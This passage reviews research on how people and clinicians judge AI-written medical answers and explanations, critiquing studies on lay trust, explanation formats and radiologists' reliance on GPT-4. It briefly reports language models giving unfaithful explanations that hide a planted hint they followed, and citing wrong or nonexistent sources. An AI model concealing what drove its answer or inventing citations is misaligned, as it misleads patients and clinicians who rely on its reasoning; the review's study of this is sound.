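Harder questions can reverse Ayers's result. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* used questions about complicated drug treatment from health professionals, mostly physicians. Evaluators rated the information in the physicians' answers as markedly better, and the proportion of answers with factual errors was three to eight times higher for the chatbot. Those error rates are of little interest now because they come from an early ChatGPT, but the contrast with Ayers suggests that a high rating on everyday questions does not carry over to specialist ones.

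### Accurate and inaccurate answers from the same model

In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (2025), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues checked whether the answers were accurate, which the forum studies had not done. They took 150 questions and doctors' replies from HealthTap, an online service where registered physicians answer the public. GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, answered the same questions, according to their preprint, *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024). Four physicians from Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco judged whether each GPT-3 answer was accurate, giving 3 points for yes, 2 for maybe and 1 for no. GPT-3 answers with at least 10 of the 12 possible points counted as high accuracy, and the other 44% counted as low.

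This definition of inaccuracy is loose. One yes and three maybes add up to 9 points, so an answer could be placed in the low-accuracy group even if no physician called it wrong.

The researchers assembled 30 doctors' replies, 30 high-accuracy AI answers and 30 low-accuracy ones. They recruited 300 lay people, 100 for each of three experiments, and showed each person ten randomly chosen question-and-answer pairs. In the first experiment, participants tried to tell the doctors' replies from the AI answers and were right about half the time, no better than chance. They were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

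In the second experiment, participants rated the answers without knowing their source. The figures below, except those in the first row, are averages on a scale from 1 to 5.

| | Doctors' replies | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Easy to understand | 3.97 | 4.58 | 4.48 |
| Trustworthy | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfactory | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
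| Would follow the advice | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Would look for more information | 3.94 | 3.65 | 3.88 |
| Would seek medical attention | 3.42 | 3.56 | 3.66 |

The high-accuracy answers were rated higher than the doctors' replies on the first four measures. The low-accuracy answers were rated easier to understand than the doctors' replies but otherwise did not differ significantly from them. The three measures of intention showed no significant differences.

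Readers judged validity with a yes or no, so we can roughly estimate how well they distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones. If we treat 95% as the share of correct answers they accepted and 87% as the share of incorrect answers they accepted, d′ is about 0.5 and the acceptance threshold is about −1.4. They had a slight ability to tell the two apart, but they accepted nearly everything. With GPT-3's actual mix of answers, 56% of them accurate, they would have been right 59% of the time, compared with 56% for someone who called every answer valid.

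Length cannot explain why readers liked the machine's answers here, since all three kinds averaged between 40 and 47 words. Shekar and colleagues also found no significant difference in emotional tone or in a standard readability score, and concluded that they had ruled out linguistic differences. That conclusion is too strong, because a readability formula is based on syllables and sentence lengths and does not detect bad spelling. One doctor's reply, about taping fingers for American football, contains "circulaiton", "iif" and a sentence that runs on for most of the paragraph. GPT-3's reply to the same question has none of these faults. Participants also rated the machine's answers as easier to understand.

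The doctors' replies are also a weak benchmark because, as PsyPost's *Startling study finds people overtrust AI generated medical advice* notes, doctors on such forums tend to volunteer their answers and probably aim to be useful, not exhaustive. The researchers sorted the machine's answers by accuracy but did not sort the doctors' 30 replies. The study therefore shows that lay people found doubtful machine answers about as credible as quick answers from doctors, some of which may also have been doubtful.

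Participants said they would follow low-accuracy advice (3.85), though slightly less than high-accuracy advice (4.00). But they were imagining themselves as the patient, and the accuracy scores do not show whether the real patient needed a doctor. The abstract makes the stronger claim that participants tended to follow potentially harmful advice and to seek unnecessary medical attention.

In the third experiment, participants read that all the answers came from a doctor, from an AI, or from a doctor assisted by an AI. The labels made little difference overall. Participants trusted the high-accuracy AI answers more when they believed a doctor had written them, but the same label did not significantly increase their trust in the low-accuracy ones. This is mildly reassuring, because it suggests that people do not automatically trust a poor answer more when it is attributed to a doctor.

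### Physicians with and without the label

In a small study, also by Shekar and colleagues, six physicians who had not taken part before rated the AI answers and the doctors' replies without knowing which was which. Their ratings of the two showed no significant difference in accuracy, strength or completeness. Three of the four original physicians rated the same material knowing the source, and they rated the AI answers lower on every measure.

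The researchers read this as bias against AI, and it may be. However, the two groups contained different people, so some of the gap could come from stricter individuals. Physicians who know a machine wrote the answer may also check it more carefully and find errors that the others miss, in which case the blinded physicians were the ones misled. The study had no reference answer independent of the raters, which would be needed to decide between these explanations.

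The result also affects the main experiments, because the physicians who sorted the AI answers into high and low accuracy were the ones who knew the source. If they were biased against AI, some "low-accuracy" answers were more accurate than their label, and the lay people who accepted them were less gullible than they seem.

### Which text readers call persuasive

Zhou, Venkatachalam and colleagues (2025), in *Communication Styles and Reader Preferences of LLM and Human Experts*, compared explanations of why a health claim is false. They collected 1,498 articles by professional fact-checkers about COVID-19 and had three language models, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral, write articles on the same claims. Then 99 American adults each read five pairs, one article by a human and one by a model, without knowing that AI was involved. The readers chose the model's article in 62% of the 495 comparisons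 on each of three questions: which was clearer, which better gave the necessary information, and which was more persuasive. On persuasiveness, they chose the human article in about 29% of comparisons and had no preference in the rest.

Automated measures gave the opposite result, scoring the models' articles lower for certainty and for three persuasive strategies: credibility, evidence and impact. Readability formulas also rated them as harder to read, although readers found them clearer. Asked why, readers praised the models' articles for being direct, calm in tone and professional in appearance. Some described the human-written articles as scattered, angry or accusatory. Zhou and colleagues add that the models tended to cite reputable sources, which made their articles look well supported even when the citations were wrong or did not exist.

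The measures may conflict with readers' judgments partly because readers saw a different set of articles. The researchers ran the measures on the whole collection, in which human articles averaged 765 words and the models' 335. The human articles shown to readers were all 250 to 350 words, chosen so that length would not reveal the source. The software that scored persuasive strategies also came from earlier work on people making requests, a different kind of writing from a fact-check. Its low scores may be a poor measure of what persuades someone reading about a virus.

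The readers' verdict does not measure persuasiveness either. Zhou and colleagues told participants beforehand that the claims were misinformation, then asked which article seemed more persuasive, not whether they had changed their minds. People can be poor judges of what would persuade them, and someone who already knows that a claim is false has little room to change their view.

### Advice that readers expect

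The content of the advice also matters, even when all of it is accurate. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026) showed 1,502 American adults short exchanges in which a fictional patient asks for help. Each participant read that the advice came from a human nurse, an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or ChatGPT. The patient wanted to lower their cholesterol in a low-risk case and had chest discomfort in a high-risk one. Half the participants saw the advice most people would expect, to cut saturated fat or go straight to the emergency department. The others saw accurate but surprising advice, such as treating the chest discomfort as acid reflux because the circumstances made a heart attack unlikely.

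Participants rated the credibility of the human nurse's advice at 3.53 out of 5, compared with 3.13 for the AI nurse's and 3.21 for ChatGPT's. Expected advice averaged 3.46 and surprising advice 3.12. Surprising advice scored 0.20 points lower than expected advice in the cholesterol case and 0.48 points lower in the chest case, and this difference did not vary reliably between human and machine sources. The human nurse's advice also scored higher in a separate case about freezing eggs.

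Landrum and colleagues conclude that the message matters more than the source. Their figures support this for whether the patient should take the advice, where expectedness accounted for about 5% of the variation and source for 1%, but not for credibility, where each accounted for about 3%. The researchers excluded anyone who could not correctly name the source, so the results apply to people who noticed it. Casual readers may react less to a label.

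A surprising but correct diagnosis is therefore at a disadvantage with lay readers, and familiarity may affect their judgement much as processing fluency does. That would be a problem for the man with the torn aorta, whose true diagnosis is rarer than the heart attack his symptoms suggest. But caution could also explain the chest case. An unnecessary trip to hospital wastes an evening, while staying at home with a heart attack can be fatal, so a cautious person might prefer the expected advice without thinking the other advice badly reasoned. The study used only one topic for each level of risk, so it cannot separate the two explanations.

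People who believed they understood their health better than most doctors rated the AI nurse as slightly more competent (a correlation of 0.18) and the human nurse as slightly less trustworthy (−0.13). These correlations are weak, but they suggest that some readers may turn to a machine because they distrust clinicians.

### Whether a trusted explanation is a faithful one

To test faithfulness (whether an explanation reflects what determined the model's answer), researchers change something in the question and check whether the answer changes as the explanation implies it should.

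*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the reasons that ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave for their answers drove those answers. Each model answered 100 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing examination and gave up to five reasons per answer, each of which had to quote a phrase from the question. The researchers then blanked out one quoted phrase at a time and asked again. Only about 10% of the removals changed the answer, and the researchers took this as a sign that the stated reasons often did not drive it.

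Their printed example shows why this is weak evidence. A baby has repeated bacterial infections, pale skin, silver hair and an unusual finding in his white blood cells. The first reason quotes "recurrent bacterial infections". With that phrase blanked out, the question still mentions that he has been in hospital several times with bacterial infections, and the other clues still point to the same rare syndrome, so a competent doctor would give the same answer. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) makes the general point that removing one step at a time cannot distinguish an unnecessary reason from one that overlaps with others.

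Afolabi and colleagues also report, incorrectly, that removals helped more often than they hurt. For ChatGPT, removing a phrase made 5% of its correct answers wrong and 31% of its wrong answers right. But ChatGPT had answered 92 questions correctly and only 8 wrongly, so the removals lost about 4.6 correct answers per hundred questions and gained about 2.5. Its overall accuracy fell from 92% to 90%, and the other two models' accuracy fell as well.

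Their experiment with hints is more convincing. The researchers added a line to each question saying that a particular option was correct. When the hint was wrong, ChatGPT chose the hinted option 74% of the time, Claude 80% and Gemini 85%. ChatGPT's accuracy dropped from 91% to 26%. Yet ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, and Claude mentioned it about half the time. An explanation that gives only medical reasons for an answer the model took from a hint is unfaithful, even though a model may reasonably treat such a line as information from the user.

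The same team had five physicians and ten lay people rate the three models' answers to 30 forum questions without knowing which model had written which. The physicians rated ChatGPT's answers as more accurate than Gemini's (4.03 against 3.49 out of 5) and much more complete (4.19 against 2.98). They scored all three models almost identically for logical consistency (4.02 to 4.10), despite the differences in accuracy. The lay readers thought all the models were about equally good and found Gemini's answers the easiest to understand, although the physicians had rated them least accurate.

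The study does not test whether people trust unfaithful explanations, though they probably do. The raters read the forum answers, and the researchers tested faithfulness on the examination questions, so nobody rated an explanation that had failed a faithfulness test.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) ran a larger removal test with six models and 150 examination questions. Each model listed the clinical concepts behind its answer, and the researchers deleted them from the question one at a time. The answer changed for 23.3% of the concepts overall, 21% for correct answers and 40% for incorrect ones. The models' stated reasons seemed to matter less when their answers were correct, which the researchers call the correctness paradox.

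A less paradoxical explanation is that an easy question usually contains several clues to the same diagnosis, so a model gets it right and keeps its answer when one clue is removed. On a hard question, the model may be nearly split between two options, so almost any change to the wording can change its answer. Bolla and colleagues' other results fit this explanation, because removing information changed more answers on harder questions and fewer when a model had answered consistently across ten repeated runs.

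Some of the changes may be noise. OpenBioLLM, the weakest of the six, gave the same answer in only 73% of repeated runs with nothing removed. Deleting a concept changed its answer 28% of the time, about as often as repeating the question might have. A control that repeated the unaltered question would have settled this, but the published method does not include one. In the worked example, two of the three concepts counted as driving the answer are DiGeorge syndrome and hypoparathyroidism. These are conclusions the model drew, not findings in the printed case, so it is unclear what the researchers deleted from the question to test them.

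The hints show directly that a correct answer does not guarantee a faithful explanation, but the claim that correct answers have less faithful explanations than wrong ones needs better evidence. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* recommends measuring faithfulness through experiments on the model instead of scoring it from the finished text, which rules out even expert ratings as a test of faithfulness.

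### From a rating to a diagnosis

Ratings are good evidence of what readers find credible. Lay readers in particular seem to rate almost any tidy medical answer highly. But these studies did not record what readers believed before they read the answers, so they cannot show that the answers changed anyone's mind.

Ratings of medical answers don't show whether anyone was harmed. If a parent trusts a poor answer about a baby's cough but sees a doctor anyway, the answer may do no harm. The physicians in Afolabi and colleagues' study rated each answer for potential harm, and the averages were low, from 1.69 to 2.04 out of 5, but they were making predictions from a text, not observing patients. Ratings of naturally written answers also can't show which feature readers responded to.

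An emergency doctor might give the paragraph about the clot four out of five for clarity and logic, but still order the scan that reveals the torn aorta. Another might rate it poorly because it seems glib, but start anti-clotting drugs because they already had a clot in mind. The ratings don't show which doctor would reach the right diagnosis, so a researcher has to ask each of them for one.

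## Experiments that change the explanation a clinician sees

In two large randomized experiments, comparable readers saw different explanations and each gave a diagnosis. In the first, a text explanation made lay people more willing to follow an AI whether it was right or wrong, while primary care physicians seemed unaffected by its mistakes. In the second, radiologists diagnosed best when the AI set out its reasoning step by step. The researchers concluded that expertise, in the first experiment, and well-laid-out reasoning, in the second, help doctors catch the AI's errors. In both experiments, the evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the headline figures suggest.

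### Four ways to explain a skin diagnosis

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 lay people to distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from nevus, a harmless mole. (*Nature Medicine* published the study under a new title in August 2026.) Participants first read a tutorial on the warning signs, such as an irregular border or several colours, and then judged 12 photographs each. An AI classifier also labelled every photograph, and the researchers chose the photographs so that it got ten right and two wrong.

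Participants received one of four kinds of help, assigned at random. Some saw only the classifier's prediction and its confidence. Others saw a heat map of the regions that had contributed most to the prediction, three similar photographs with the same label, or a text explanation. About half made their own diagnosis before they saw any of this, and the rest saw it from the start.

The classifier made each diagnosis, and GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can read images, wrote the explanation. The researchers gave GPT-4V each photograph with the classifier's label, right or wrong, and told it to explain the diagnosis in short bullet points. This kept the diagnosis fixed while the explanation varied. The explanation could not be a faithful account of the classifier's reasoning, because a different model wrote it. The researchers also told GPT-4V to list only criteria it was certain of and nothing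 else, which left no room to express doubt about the label.

The table shows how far lay people's accuracy changed, in percentage points, once they had seen the AI's answer.

| What participants saw | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Text explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

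In a task with only two possible answers, the gains and losses both measure how far people moved towards the AI's answer. Text moved them 4.8 points further than the bare prediction did when the AI was right, and 6.5 points further when it was wrong. So text seems to have made people more willing to accept the AI's answer without helping them tell right predictions from wrong ones.

Text still gave the best overall result, because the classifier was right five times out of six. If people responded the same way to a less accurate classifier, text would beat the bare prediction as long as the classifier was right more than about 58% of the time. A usable product should easily exceed that. But overall accuracy treats a missed melanoma and a false alarm as equally bad. Across all four kinds of help, the AI reduced false alarms, raising accuracy on harmless moles by 11 points, but it raised accuracy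 on melanomas by only half a point, which could be chance.

The statistical evidence is weaker than the table suggests. After the researchers adjusted for age, experience and other differences between participants, results with text did not differ reliably from results with the prediction alone, either when the AI was right (p = 0.18) or when it was wrong (p = 0.11). Only the combined effect was significant, with the gap between people's gains from correct advice and their losses from wrong advice 11 points wider with text (p = 0.03). This is reasonable evidence that text makes lay people defer more to the AI, but the exact size of the extra loss from wrong advice is uncertain.

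One printed example shows how the text misled people. The photograph showed an unusual-looking but harmless mole, which the classifier had labelled melanoma. GPT-4V supported the label with remarks such as "The shape of one half does not match the other half". According to Xu and colleagues, the explanations more often cited a sign that was only partly present or hard to see, and seldom one that was absent. When the AI was wrong, people who read text were also worse at matching their confidence to their accuracy than people who saw the other kinds of help.

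Three dermatologists rated the heat maps, similar photographs and texts for correctness and informativeness. When the AI was right but the explanation was poor, lay people gained about 11 points more from text than from a heat map, and about 9 points more from text than from similar photographs. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT News report on the published study, Zewe says that lay people found vague or generic explanations more convincing. The preprint's comparisons support the weaker claim that poor text persuaded people more than poor pictures did, but they do not show that vague text was more persuasive than precise text.

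### Whether expertise protected the physicians

Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task. Each physician also saw 12 photographs, but had to type up to three diagnoses per photograph without any information about the patient. Most of the photographs showed one of four conditions, including Lyme disease and a rare skin lymphoma, that doctors had diagnosed less well on dark skin in earlier research. On average, the AI diagnosed 79% of the photographs correctly.

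Without help, the physicians' first answer was correct 11.5% of the time. Seeing the AI's answer raised this by 21.5 percentage points overall. The gain was 25.8 points with the bare prediction, about 21 with a heat map or similar photographs, and 17.7 with a text explanation. Clinicians did best on average with only a prediction, as Zewe reports, but the eight-point gap between the bare prediction and text could easily be chance.

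When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy changed by about two points at most, whichever explanation they saw. Xu and colleagues conclude that medical expertise acts as a "cognitive firewall", because physicians use an explanation to check a belief they already hold, while lay people use it to form one. This is a plausible account of how experts read, but the accuracy figures are a poor test of it.

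However, the physicians were right only 11.5% of the time to begin with, so they had much less accuracy to lose than the lay people, who started at about 70%. If a physician misdiagnoses a rash and then adopts a different wrong answer from the AI, the advice has misled them but their accuracy has not changed.

By a rough calculation, the experiment could easily have missed an effect on physicians as large as the one on lay people. If the eight groups were about equal in size, about 19 physicians made their own diagnosis before reading a text explanation. Together they saw about 48 wrong predictions, and at 11.5% accuracy they would have diagnosed five or six of those cases correctly on their own. Accuracy among lay people who read text fell 21 percentage points from about 70%, a loss of 30% of their correct answers. If the physicians had lost the same share, they would have lost about two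 correct answers.

Xu and colleagues also report the share of participants they call deferential, meaning those who never gave a correct answer in a case where the AI was wrong. This measure has the same weakness. A physician who ignored the AI completely and was right 11.5% of the time would have about a three in four chance of getting every one of those two or three cases wrong and being counted as deferential. For a lay person judging moles, the chance is about 9%.

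This also weakens their finding that deferential people performed worse before they saw the AI's answer (65.8% against 72.5% among the lay people). Xu and colleagues take it to mean that the users who most need help are the most easily misled. They may be right, but less skilled people are more likely to answer incorrectly on the cases the AI gets wrong, whether or not they listen to it, so the definition of deference produces some of the difference by itself.

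### The medical students

Lay people and physicians did different tasks, so Xu and colleagues also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. After adjustment, the share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points higher among the students (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 13.0). It was also 7.3 points higher among participants who rated their own knowledge of skin disease as low.

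This removes the difference in task but doesn't fix the measure. Students probably know less dermatology, so more of them would count as deferential even if they followed the AI no more readily than the physicians did. For example, if the students were right 8% of the time without help and everyone ignored the AI, the measure would still show a gap of seven or eight points. The researchers adjusted for self-rated knowledge, but not for how well each person diagnosed without help.

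*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's biomedical informatics department at Columbia, goes further and says that resilience "scaled directly with real-world clinical experience". The preprint does not show a steady trend. Compared with people who had one to three years of medical experience, those with ten to twenty years were 16 points less likely to be deferential, but those with more than twenty years were only 3 points less likely, a difference that could be due to chance. Scores on a short test of trick arithmetic questions predicted deference more reliably than most of the experience categories.

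There is also a small doubt about whether all the participants were physicians. The researchers recruited them through hospital networks and online medical platforms, and the regression tables include an under-18 age group, so at least one participant gave a wrong age or was not a physician.

Some of the evidence favours the researchers' view. Physicians who read text explanations matched their confidence to their accuracy better (a correlation of 0.49) than physicians without AI (0.08), and better than those with the other kinds of help when the AI was wrong. An accuracy floor doesn't obviously explain this. The groups were small, but the result suggests that the text made some physicians think harder about how sure they should be.

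A better test would count how often a physician's final diagnosis matched the AI's wrong one, and compare this with how often physicians gave that same wrong answer unaided. Researchers could also test doctors who are already good at the task. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists judged skin lesions with an AI's prediction alone and then with explanations as well. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on melanomas and their accuracy on harmless lesions, rose from 79.9% to 82.7%. But 20 did worse with explanations, 34 did better and 22 did not change. An earlier experiment, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, found that explanations also raised dermatologists' trust in the AI and confidence in their own diagnoses. So specialists can gain from explanations on average,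 though in some cases the explanation could still have led them to accept a wrong prediction.

### Seeing the AI's answer first

Among physicians who read text explanations, the share who were deferential was 19 percentage points higher when they saw the AI's answer first than when they made their own diagnosis first. This was the largest increase for any kind of explanation. Columbia DBMI presents it as the weak point in the physicians' firewall, and Xu and colleagues call the results on order "clear evidence" that clinicians should commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's.

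That claim is too strong, because with about 19 physicians in each group, 19 points is a difference of roughly four people. After the researchers adjusted for experience and other characteristics, the gap shrank to 12 points and was not significant (p = 0.15). Among lay people, the increase averaged 8 points across the four kinds of help and was not reliable either. By the end of the experiment, the order had made no detectable difference to overall accuracy among physicians or lay people.

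Still, order quite likely matters, because Berger and colleagues found that people who have committed to an answer are hard to move in either direction. This could explain why Xu and colleagues found weak evidence of more deference and no change in accuracy. Making doctors diagnose first may prevent some errors but also some corrections.

### Three formats for radiologists

Spitzer and colleagues tested 101 American radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each diagnosed the same 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge, for a total of 2,020 assessments. Each case had a short description and one or two scans, and the radiologists typed their diagnosis instead of choosing from a list. Twenty-four radiologists worked without AI. The others received advice from OpenAI's GPT-4 in one of three formats: a brief answer (24 radiologists), a ranked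 list of five possible diagnoses with reasons (30), or a step-by-step explanation of a single diagnosis (23).

The radiologists who read step-by-step explanations were the most accurate. Their accuracy was 12.2 percentage points higher than the group without AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2), 7.2 points higher than the group given the brief answer and 9.7 points higher than the group given the ranked list. Neither the brief answer nor the ranked list reliably improved accuracy compared with no AI. The step-by-step group tended to do best among both more and less experienced radiologists.

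Xu and colleagues kept the diagnosis fixed, but Spitzer and colleagues gave GPT-4 a different prompt for each format, which affected its diagnosis as well as its explanation. The step-by-step diagnosis was right in 16 of the 20 cases, the brief answer in 15 and the first entry on the list in 13.

In the case Spitzer and colleagues print in full, the step-by-step answer and the ranked list gave different diagnoses. A 59-year-old woman, blind in her right eye for several years, developed pain in it. Scans showed a mass in the eye socket and signs of cancer in her liver, lymph nodes and spine. She had uveal melanoma, a cancer that starts inside the eye. The step-by-step answer was metastatic melanoma of the eye, with six reasons under separate headings. The ranked list put metastatic carcinoma first and omitted melanoma. Radiologists given the list therefore had to overcome a wrong suggestion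 that those given the step-by-step text never saw.

In the example, even the "brief" answer gave reasons, in three short paragraphs, for suspecting an eye cancer that had spread. Brief answers averaged 63 words, compared with 189 for step-by-step text and 209 for lists, so the comparison is between short and long explanations. The longer text was not always better reasoned. One of the six headings in the step-by-step answer was "Pathological Confirmation", although the case description gave no laboratory result.

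### Whether the reasoning helped them catch errors

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians judge when to follow or overrule the model. They base this on adherence, the share of cases in which a radiologist's diagnosis matched the model's, or matched the first entry when the model gave a list. The table separates cases by whether the model's diagnosis and its explanation were correct.

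| Diagnosis | Explanation | Brief answer | Ranked list | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Correct | Incorrect | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Wrong | Correct | 25.0% | 63.3% | No cases |
| Wrong | Incorrect | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis 30.4% of the time with step-by-step text and up to 80.0% of the time with a ranked list. They followed wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step text as with the brief answer, even though the step-by-step text was three times as long.

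The step-by-step group did better than the brief-answer group partly because it had one more correct diagnosis to follow. If radiologists reach the right answer 90% of the time with correct advice and 30% of the time with wrong advice, one more correct diagnosis in 20 cases raises their accuracy by three points, a good part of the 7.2-point advantage. It probably doesn't explain all of the advantage, because the step-by-step group still did better after the researchers adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct (p = 0.016). The table suggests that the rest came from accepting correct diagnoses more often, mainly those with faulty explanations.

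The radiologists accepted correct diagnoses slightly more often when the explanation contained errors (94.0%) than when it did not (90.8%). This counts against the idea that they were checking the reasoning, because errors in the steps should have made them more cautious. They may have confirmed the diagnosis from the scans and ignored the errors, which would be sensible. Or the text may have persuaded them, and the diagnosis happened to be right.

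In the other two formats, clinicians followed correct diagnoses less often when the explanation was faulty, by 9 points for brief answers and 13 for lists. Whether the diagnosis was correct still mattered much more than whether the explanation was correct. These comparisons are between different cases, so some of the differences may reflect how hard the cases were.

All the figures for wrong diagnoses come from only four cases with step-by-step text, five with brief answers and seven with lists. Even if every radiologist's decision were independent, the true difference between step-by-step text and brief answers could be more than ten points in either direction. The uncertainty is larger still because one unusually tempting wrong diagnosis would affect everyone who saw it, so the decisions are not independent. The experiment therefore cannot rule out that step-by-step text helps radiologists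 catch errors, or that it misleads them.

Spitzer and colleagues also compared the formats using only cases in which the diagnosis and explanation were correct in all three formats or incorrect in all three. Accuracy was 78% without AI, 90% with brief answers, 96% with lists and 94% with step-by-step text, and the step-by-step format no longer had a significant advantage. Such high accuracy suggests that the model was right in nearly all of these cases, so the comparison provides little evidence about how well clinicians catch its errors. It does suggest that correct lists do no harm.

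Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the lists did so badly when they were wrong because five named options look like a complete set, so a doctor stops looking for a sixth. They also say that the lists lacked explicit reasoning, but the one they print gives reasons for and against every entry. In three of the seven cases where the first entry was wrong, the correct diagnosis was second on the list, so radiologists' tendency to choose the first entry may matter as much as the lists' apparent completeness. The radiologists did not seem to notice the problem, because they found the advice about equally helpful in all three formats.

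These results test expertise better than the skin experiment does, because the radiologists were good at the task. The published figures imply that they were right in roughly 60 to 70% of cases without AI, so their accuracy had room to fall. Even with the two safer formats, specialists working in their own field gave the same diagnosis as the model in a quarter to a third of the cases where it was wrong. Some would have made the same mistake without AI, but the adherence figures can't show how many because they cover only the groups that received advice.

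### Text and heat maps in chest X-rays

Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, had already compared text explanations with heat maps. They recruited 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 X-rays in four blocks of 20. One block showed only the AI's suggestion, and the others added a heat map, a text explanation, or both. For each suggestion, such as "pneumonia", participants said whether the condition was definitely present, maybe present or not present. The AI was right 70% of the time.

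The same image classifier made the suggestions in every block, although participants believed they were using four different AI systems. The text came from a model trained on real radiology reports, so it included the kind of hedging radiologists use. GPT-4V's bullet points for the skin photographs contained no hedging because the prompt prohibited it.

Text explanations led these clinicians to rely on the AI too much. Adding a heat map to the text reduced this overreliance, and the combination was the most useful of the four, possibly because a heat map lets the reader check the text. If the text describes a shadow at the base of the lung but the map highlights the shoulder, the reader can tell that something is wrong.

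Kayser and colleagues also asked three radiologists to rate each explanation's factual correctness from 1 to 7. Explanations helped participants when their correctness matched that of the AI's diagnosis and did harm when it did not. In one example, the AI wrongly suggested bleeding into the air sacs of the lung. Its explanation was rated highly, and participants agreed with the AI more often than when they saw no explanation. In another, the AI wrongly suggested a partly collapsed lung, and its low-rated explanation helped participants see the mistake. The first example is similar to the paragraph about the clot.

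### Why the results conflict

Kayser and colleagues found that text explanations made clinicians rely too much on the AI. Spitzer and colleagues found that radiologists relied on wrong diagnoses about equally with brief and step-by-step text. The results are compatible if most of the effect comes from the first few sentences of reasons. Kayser's chest X-ray study compared text with no text, but Spitzer's brief answers included reasons, so they may have produced much of the effect themselves. No experiment here tested a bare diagnosis, a short explanation and a long one on the same cases.

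They also disagree about whether the explanation's correctness matters. Kayser and colleagues chose explanations that ranged from very poor to very good, which makes an effect easier to find. Their participants were not specialists, so they may have relied more on the explanation where a radiologist would trust the scan. The same difference could explain why text helped the radiologists most and the primary care physicians least, though the primary care result may be due to chance.

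Where the studies overlap, they agree that a text explanation can make a non-specialist reader more willing to accept a wrong diagnosis, but the results for specialists are unclear. Both newer experiments used versions of GPT-4, which is well behind current models. Better models will be wrong less often, but these results do not show whether the remaining errors will be easier or harder for doctors to spot.

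None of the three studies varied only the quality of the prose. Xu and colleagues attribute the effect on lay people to a fluent narrative being easier to follow than a heat map is to interpret. But their prompt asked GPT-4V for bullet points that were as short as possible. Their participants followed wrong advice after reading a terse list of reasons, so the reasons may have persuaded them much more than the writing did.

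## Clinicians given well-written advice that is wrong

Clinicians accepted wrong advice from machines long before machines could write a paragraph. Electrocardiogram machines print a short diagnosis beside the trace. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of cases in which these machines had wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of these cases, and in 10% they prescribed unnecessary drugs for heart rhythm and clotting. This is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice when one's own knowledge or the evidence contradicts it.

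A printed diagnosis of a few words can therefore mislead a clinician even without fluent prose. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviewed research on AI and physicians' reasoning and found no study that had tested the effect of fluent language on automation bias. A study of chest imaging published that August comes closer than most, because it related the quality of a model's reasons to how readers responded to its mistakes.

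### Better-argued mistakes in chest imaging

Song and colleagues at Seoul National University Hospital had ten readers diagnose 100 chest cases from X-rays, CT, MRI or PET scans. According to *Expertise is what separates help from trap*, a post by the imaging vendor RT Medical, the cases came from a Korean teaching series and readers chose from a list of possible diagnoses. The readers worked without help in the first session and with a language model's suggestion and rationale in the second.

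The researchers used two set-ups to get a good adviser and a bad one. In the first, GPT-5 read the clinical details and a radiologist's written description of the images, and was right in 76% of cases. In the second, the older GPT-4o received the clinical details and the images, and was right in 27%. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*, a trade report on the study, attributes the higher accuracy to the written descriptions. But the two set-ups also used different models, so the descriptions may explain only part of the difference.

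Each rationale had a quality score out of five. When the rationale had a higher score, readers were more likely to accept a wrong suggestion (odds ratio 1.71) and less likely to reject a correct one (odds ratio 0.79).

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. If readers accept 40% of wrong suggestions, the odds of acceptance are 0.4/0.6, or 0.67. An odds ratio multiplies the odds, so a ratio of 1.71 raises them from 0.67 to 1.14, a probability of 53%. The table shows the same conversion for the main results, using invented starting figures and assuming each ratio applies to one step up the scale.

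| What goes up by one step | Outcome | Odds ratio | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale quality | Reader accepts a wrong suggestion | 1.71 | 40% | 53% |
| Rationale quality | Reader rejects a correct suggestion | 0.79 | 20% | 16% |
| Reader's expertise | Reader accepts a wrong suggestion | 0.54 | 40% | 26% |
| Reader's own confidence | Reader accepts a wrong suggestion | 0.80 | 40% | 35% |

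With these figures, better rationales make readers more lenient and also worse at telling right suggestions from wrong ones. Acceptance of correct suggestions rises from 80% to 84% and acceptance of wrong ones from 40% to 53%, so d′ falls from 1.09 to about 0.89 and the acceptance threshold from −0.29 to about −0.53. The fall in the threshold is the safer conclusion, because the loss of discrimination depends on the gap between the two odds ratios, which could be partly chance.

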